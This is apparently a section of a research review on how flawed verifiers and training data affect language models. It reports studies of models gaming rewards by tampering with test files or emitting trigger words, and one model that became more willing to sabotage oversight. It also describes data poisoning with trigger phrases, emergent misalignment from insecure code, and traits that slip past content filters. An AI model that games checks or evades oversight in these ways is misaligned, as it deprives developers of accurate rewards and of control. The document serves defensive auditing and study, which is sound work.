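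Egashira and colleagues tested partial checking by switching between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step fixed most of the damage in the runs that had plateaued. The "python" runs still collapsed unless the perfect verifier was used on every second step. At that rate, "python" is rewarded about half the time on average, the same rate at which it did no harm in the earlier test. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct work.

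Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 and 14 billion. They retrained two judges on examples of worthless opening sentences, which almost eliminated the problem on a fixed set of empty answers, but they did not train a model against the new judges.

Li, Wu and Liu ran that kind of test with a retrained judge. False positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, out of 8,000 responses, and none of the ten runs collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 percent of the time. A model trained for longer might find some of those inputs too.

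### Audits

When a reviewer removes 90% of the copies of an error from a text corpus, a model that imitates the corpus makes the error about a tenth as often. The next table applies the formula from the worked example to an exploit that an audit has made rarer but not eliminated.

| Flaw's starting share | After imitation | After RL with β = 0.1 | After RL with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 52% | 99.9% |
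| 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% | 99.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 55% |

With weak limits on optimization, closing 90 percent of the routes to an exploit barely changes the final result. But the formula assumes unlimited training. A model that makes 320,000 attempts per pass would probably not try a one-in-a-million exploit in the first pass, so a very thorough audit could still keep the model from finding it.

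Audits are also more useful during training than before it. If an exploit occurs in 0.1 percent of the starting model's attempts, an auditor who reads 100 of them has a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would have to read about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Once the exploit occurs in half of all attempts, reading five gives a 97 percent chance. The auditor still has to recognize the exploit, which is easy if it is an empty answer but may be hard if it is a subtle mistake in a long program.

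Khalifa and colleagues provide the best evidence that checking data before RL can help. When they removed all the cheating examples from the SFT set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during RL, even though it could still edit the test file. It solved about 78 percent of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. Removing the examples might not work for the two models that learned to cheat without them.

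When the reward for cheating was reduced by 25 to 75 percent, cheating fell below 20 percent of attempts, and the model kept getting better at the real task. Reducing the reward is practical here because a simple program can detect the cheating by checking which files the model has changed. Strict instructions not to tamper with the test stopped the cheating, but the model also stopped solving the problems.

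Checking a verifier for exploits may cost much less than having experts write each task. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for a total of $3.60, and a set of stricter graders that cut the rate of exploits by AI agents from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering their success rate. Neither result comes from a training run, where a model has far more chances to find any remaining flaws. If such repairs still work in training, a developer with thousands of cheap tasks could afford them too.

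## Exceptions in both directions: examples that imitation does not dilute, reward flaws that do little harm

Imitation tends to average flaws out and RL tends to amplify them, as the difference between the two gradients suggests, but both tendencies have important exceptions. A few bad documents can do harm even in a large corpus, and some verifier errors do little. "Quality" here still means correctness, first of training text and then of rewards.

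### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting documents in a training set so that models trained on it learn a behavior the attacker wants. If imitation averaged its data, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, so poisoning would get harder as corpora grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

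Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden some dilution, so the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. The number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share. The same was true in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

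Dilution fails here because the clean text does not contain the trigger. Imitation trains a model to show a behavior about as often as the examples do in similar contexts. Every text that contains the trigger also shows the planted behavior, so adding text without the trigger barely changes what the model does when the trigger appears. Clean text does have some effect, since a similar planted behavior slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training without poisoned documents. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

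Random inspection would almost certainly miss these documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest corpus would contain about 155 million documents of that length. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

Accidental flaws seldom come with a secret phrase, but they can appear in a distinctive context. If one supplier's fine-tuning examples all use an unusual layout and contain the same mistake, that layout could later trigger the same mistake in the model.

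### Bad advice with a common character

Flawed examples can also reinforce one another without any trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Every set of wrong answers they tried had a similar effect, while matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers, which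 are harder for auditors to catch, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

They traced the effect to patterns in the model's internal activity. One, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, and the easiest way to make a lot of bad advice more probable is to write more like a character who would give it.

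This explains why the errors don't average out. To use invented numbers, suppose each example pushes the model one unit in a direction of its own and 0.1 units in a direction they all share. After 6,000 examples, the individual pushes mostly cancel, leaving about √6,000, or 77 units, while the shared pushes add up to 600. A wrong fact about brakes and a wrong fact about hangovers have almost nothing in common except that a careless or malicious adviser might state both, so the shared push is probably toward acting like such an adviser.

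*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthened its effect instead of diluting it. This result fits this account, though it comes from only one model.

The trait that the examples share need not be visible in the text. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. No filter that judges examples one at a time by their content would have detected the shared trait.

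### Clean data that hides the flaw

Mixing in enough good examples can prevent misaligned answers, but even a small share of bad ones can change the model internally. Wang and colleagues kept the set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once subtly wrong health advice reached 25 percent of the data, or insecure code 75 percent. The toxic persona pattern was already more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad. In the same study, fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1 percent.

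These tests used ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat answers, then tested them on ordinary questions with and without an added instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure training examples.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction, up to 90% insecure code | With the instruction, 20% insecure code | With the instruction, 90% insecure code |
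|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Reducing the insecure code from 90 to 20 percent of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data lowered misalignment by only about a tenth when the cue was present. Models fine-tuned on the insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat answers passed the ordinary tests but failed tests that included cues related to code.

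The OpenAI models had become mildly misaligned on ordinary questions when 75 percent of their training data was insecure code, while GPT-4o here gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time with 90 percent insecure code. The graders differed, but the choice of clean data probably matters too. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the request did not indicate which kind of answer would follow. The chat data used here let GPT-4o learn to behave well in conversation and badly when code was involved.

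Even when harmful examples are mixed with clean data of the same type, a cue can still trigger misalignment. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

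Dilution can leave misalignment that even ordinary tests detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly in some cases and never eliminated it. The subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

Rewards can produce the same kind of generalization. When Wang and colleagues used RL to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that gave wrong answers higher scores, it too became misaligned on unrelated questions. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not show this broad misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Buyers of environments should therefore test for cheating in settings that resemble the flawed tasks as well as in general conversation.

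### Random errors in the reward

The second half of the rule, that RL amplifies flaws, fails most clearly when a verifier's errors are random. Rad and colleagues analyze this case with a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If a verifier rewards 30 percent of wrong attempts and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, a correct attempt earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.3. J is the difference between the two, 0.5. As long as J is positive, correct attempts earn more and become more common. At zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero, training makes the model worse.

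For a simplified model trained with GRPO, they derive the speed at which w, the share of wrong attempts, changes:

change in w = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the attempts are wrong, the verifier with J = 0.5 trains the model at about half the speed of a perfect one. False negatives also slow the final stage. Cutting the last remaining errors to a tenth takes about ten times as much training if the verifier sometimes rejects correct work, but only about three times as much if it never does. With unlimited training, the model reaches the same accuracy in either case.

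In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. With limited training budgets, however, errors lowered the final results. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with a perfect verifier. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so verifiers with the same J are not always equally good.

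J is also a poor measure of an exploitable flaw. In the earlier worked example, where the exploit initially appears in 0.1 percent of attempts, the verifier's J is above 0.998 before training because the verifier wrongly rewards only the exploit, which is still rare. After training with β = 0.05, nearly every attempt is an exploit, and the same verifier's J is below 0.001. A developer who measures J only once, on the starting model's attempts, will not anticipate this drop. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift as a model changes.

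### Flipped rewards

Models can tolerate many random errors in the reward. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on a fixed percentage of mathematics questions. With rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.9 percent when every reward was correct.

Always answering correctly earns the reward on 60 percent of these questions, and always answering wrongly earns it on 40 percent. The difference, 0.2, equals J. A model could do better than either policy by recognizing the reversed questions, but it can't identify them from their wording if the experimenters choose them at random. When half the questions are reversed, the two policies earn the same reward, and the model learned nothing.

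This tolerance does not extend to every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent of questions reversed, even though J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. How the errors are grouped also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of up to 15 percent of whole groups of attempts left the best validation score within 2 points of normal, but reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because individual errors give different rewards to attempts that should get the same one. If all eight attempts at a task fail, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If each reward instead has an independent 10 percent chance of being reversed, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one failed attempt is rewarded and therefore reinforced.

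Reward errors that match the model's own mistakes are worse than random ones, because they reward what the model would have written anyway. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Leaky unit tests

Real verifier errors are seldom random. A set of unit tests that misses a bug will miss it every time, and a model could in principle learn to write programs with that bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether this happens. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the results.

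The tasks come from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems with GRPO. One condition rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests. The two conditions were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 400 steps.

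Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. But when all models were scored with the extra tests on 292 problems not used in training, those trained with the original tests were only 0.20 points behind those trained with the extra tests. The 95 percent upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the limit.

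False positives made up about 15 percent of rewarded attempts throughout training and did not become more common, even in a follow-up that doubled the number of steps. There was no KL penalty to hold them back. Their causes suggest why they did not spread:

- The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so training had not invented them.
- On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another.
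- When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, both earned the same reward, so GRPO had no reason to prefer the wrong one.

Each leak rewards a particular bug in a particular problem, and no single habit earns a reward across many problems. With Egashira and colleagues' planted triggers, by contrast, one word worked on every question. The leaks still reinforced some bugs. In roughly 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive.

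The extra tests also had flaws. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model and confirmed only 48 percent as wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty or used an invalid input. A developer who simply adds more tests may replace false positives with false negatives.

An important weakness of the experiment is that the models learned little. They gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems, so the permitted loss of 1.5 points was more than half of the improvement. The estimated gap is much smaller than the permitted loss, but a small model trained for 400 steps on short problems also has little opportunity to discover an exploit. An exploratory comparison hinted at some harm, with the first model ending 1.6 points behind on held-out problems whose own original tests were leaky. However, five problems accounted for most of this difference,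 and the other two models did not clearly show the same effect.

The audit that preceded training may be the most useful result for people who build environments. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 46 percent of rewarded attempts were false positives on problems with any such program, compared with 2 percent on the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives. The audit needs a stricter verifier, but it can use one that is too slow or expensive for training.

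### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The theory predicts no improvement, because J is zero for a random reward.

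The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers disagree about the reason:

- **Clipping:** GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favors answers the model already tends to give, and that Qwen's habit of reasoning in the form of program code works well on these problems.
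- **Contamination:** Given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Training may therefore have helped it recall problems it had seen. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength:** Another group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family as well.

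The contamination figures are hard to dismiss, but they do not explain gains on other families of models, so the dispute is unresolved. If the model already had the ability, the random reward did not need to contain information. Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment with one training problem also suggests that the ability was already there, since a smaller Qwen model improved greatly with no reward. The 40 percent result from Lv and colleagues also comes from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH500, and may partly have the same cause. The Llama model that collapsed at 30 percent had less existing ability to draw on.

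A rise in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an environment's verifier works. A buyer can check by training a second copy of the model on the same tasks with random rewards. If the copy's score rises nearly as much, the verifier contributed little to the gain. The comparison is more reliable with models from at least two families and a benchmark released after all of them.

### Structure and reachability

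The harm a flaw does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether its instances have something in common and whether the model will encounter it. The common element might be a trigger phrase, a kind of adviser or a habit that earns rewards on many tasks. The model encounters it by meeting the trigger in use or producing the habit during training. The 250 poisoned documents were a tiny fraction of the corpus but shared a trigger, while the reversed rewards affected 40 percent of questions but had no pattern that the model could use.

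A model can start exploiting a reward flaw late in training, even if it didn't earlier. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers planted eight biases in a model that judged answers. The models in training began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases less related to the task. All eight would have seemed harmless to a developer who stopped training after 50 steps.

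The share of wrong answers a verifier catches also changes with the model's ability. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. Zhang's reassuring result for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may therefore not hold for a much stronger model attempting longer tasks, even with the same tests.

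An auditor with limited time should first look for a single behavior that would earn rewards on many tasks, even if the starting model rarely tries it. Unrelated mistakes in individual tests are less urgent, even if there are more of them.
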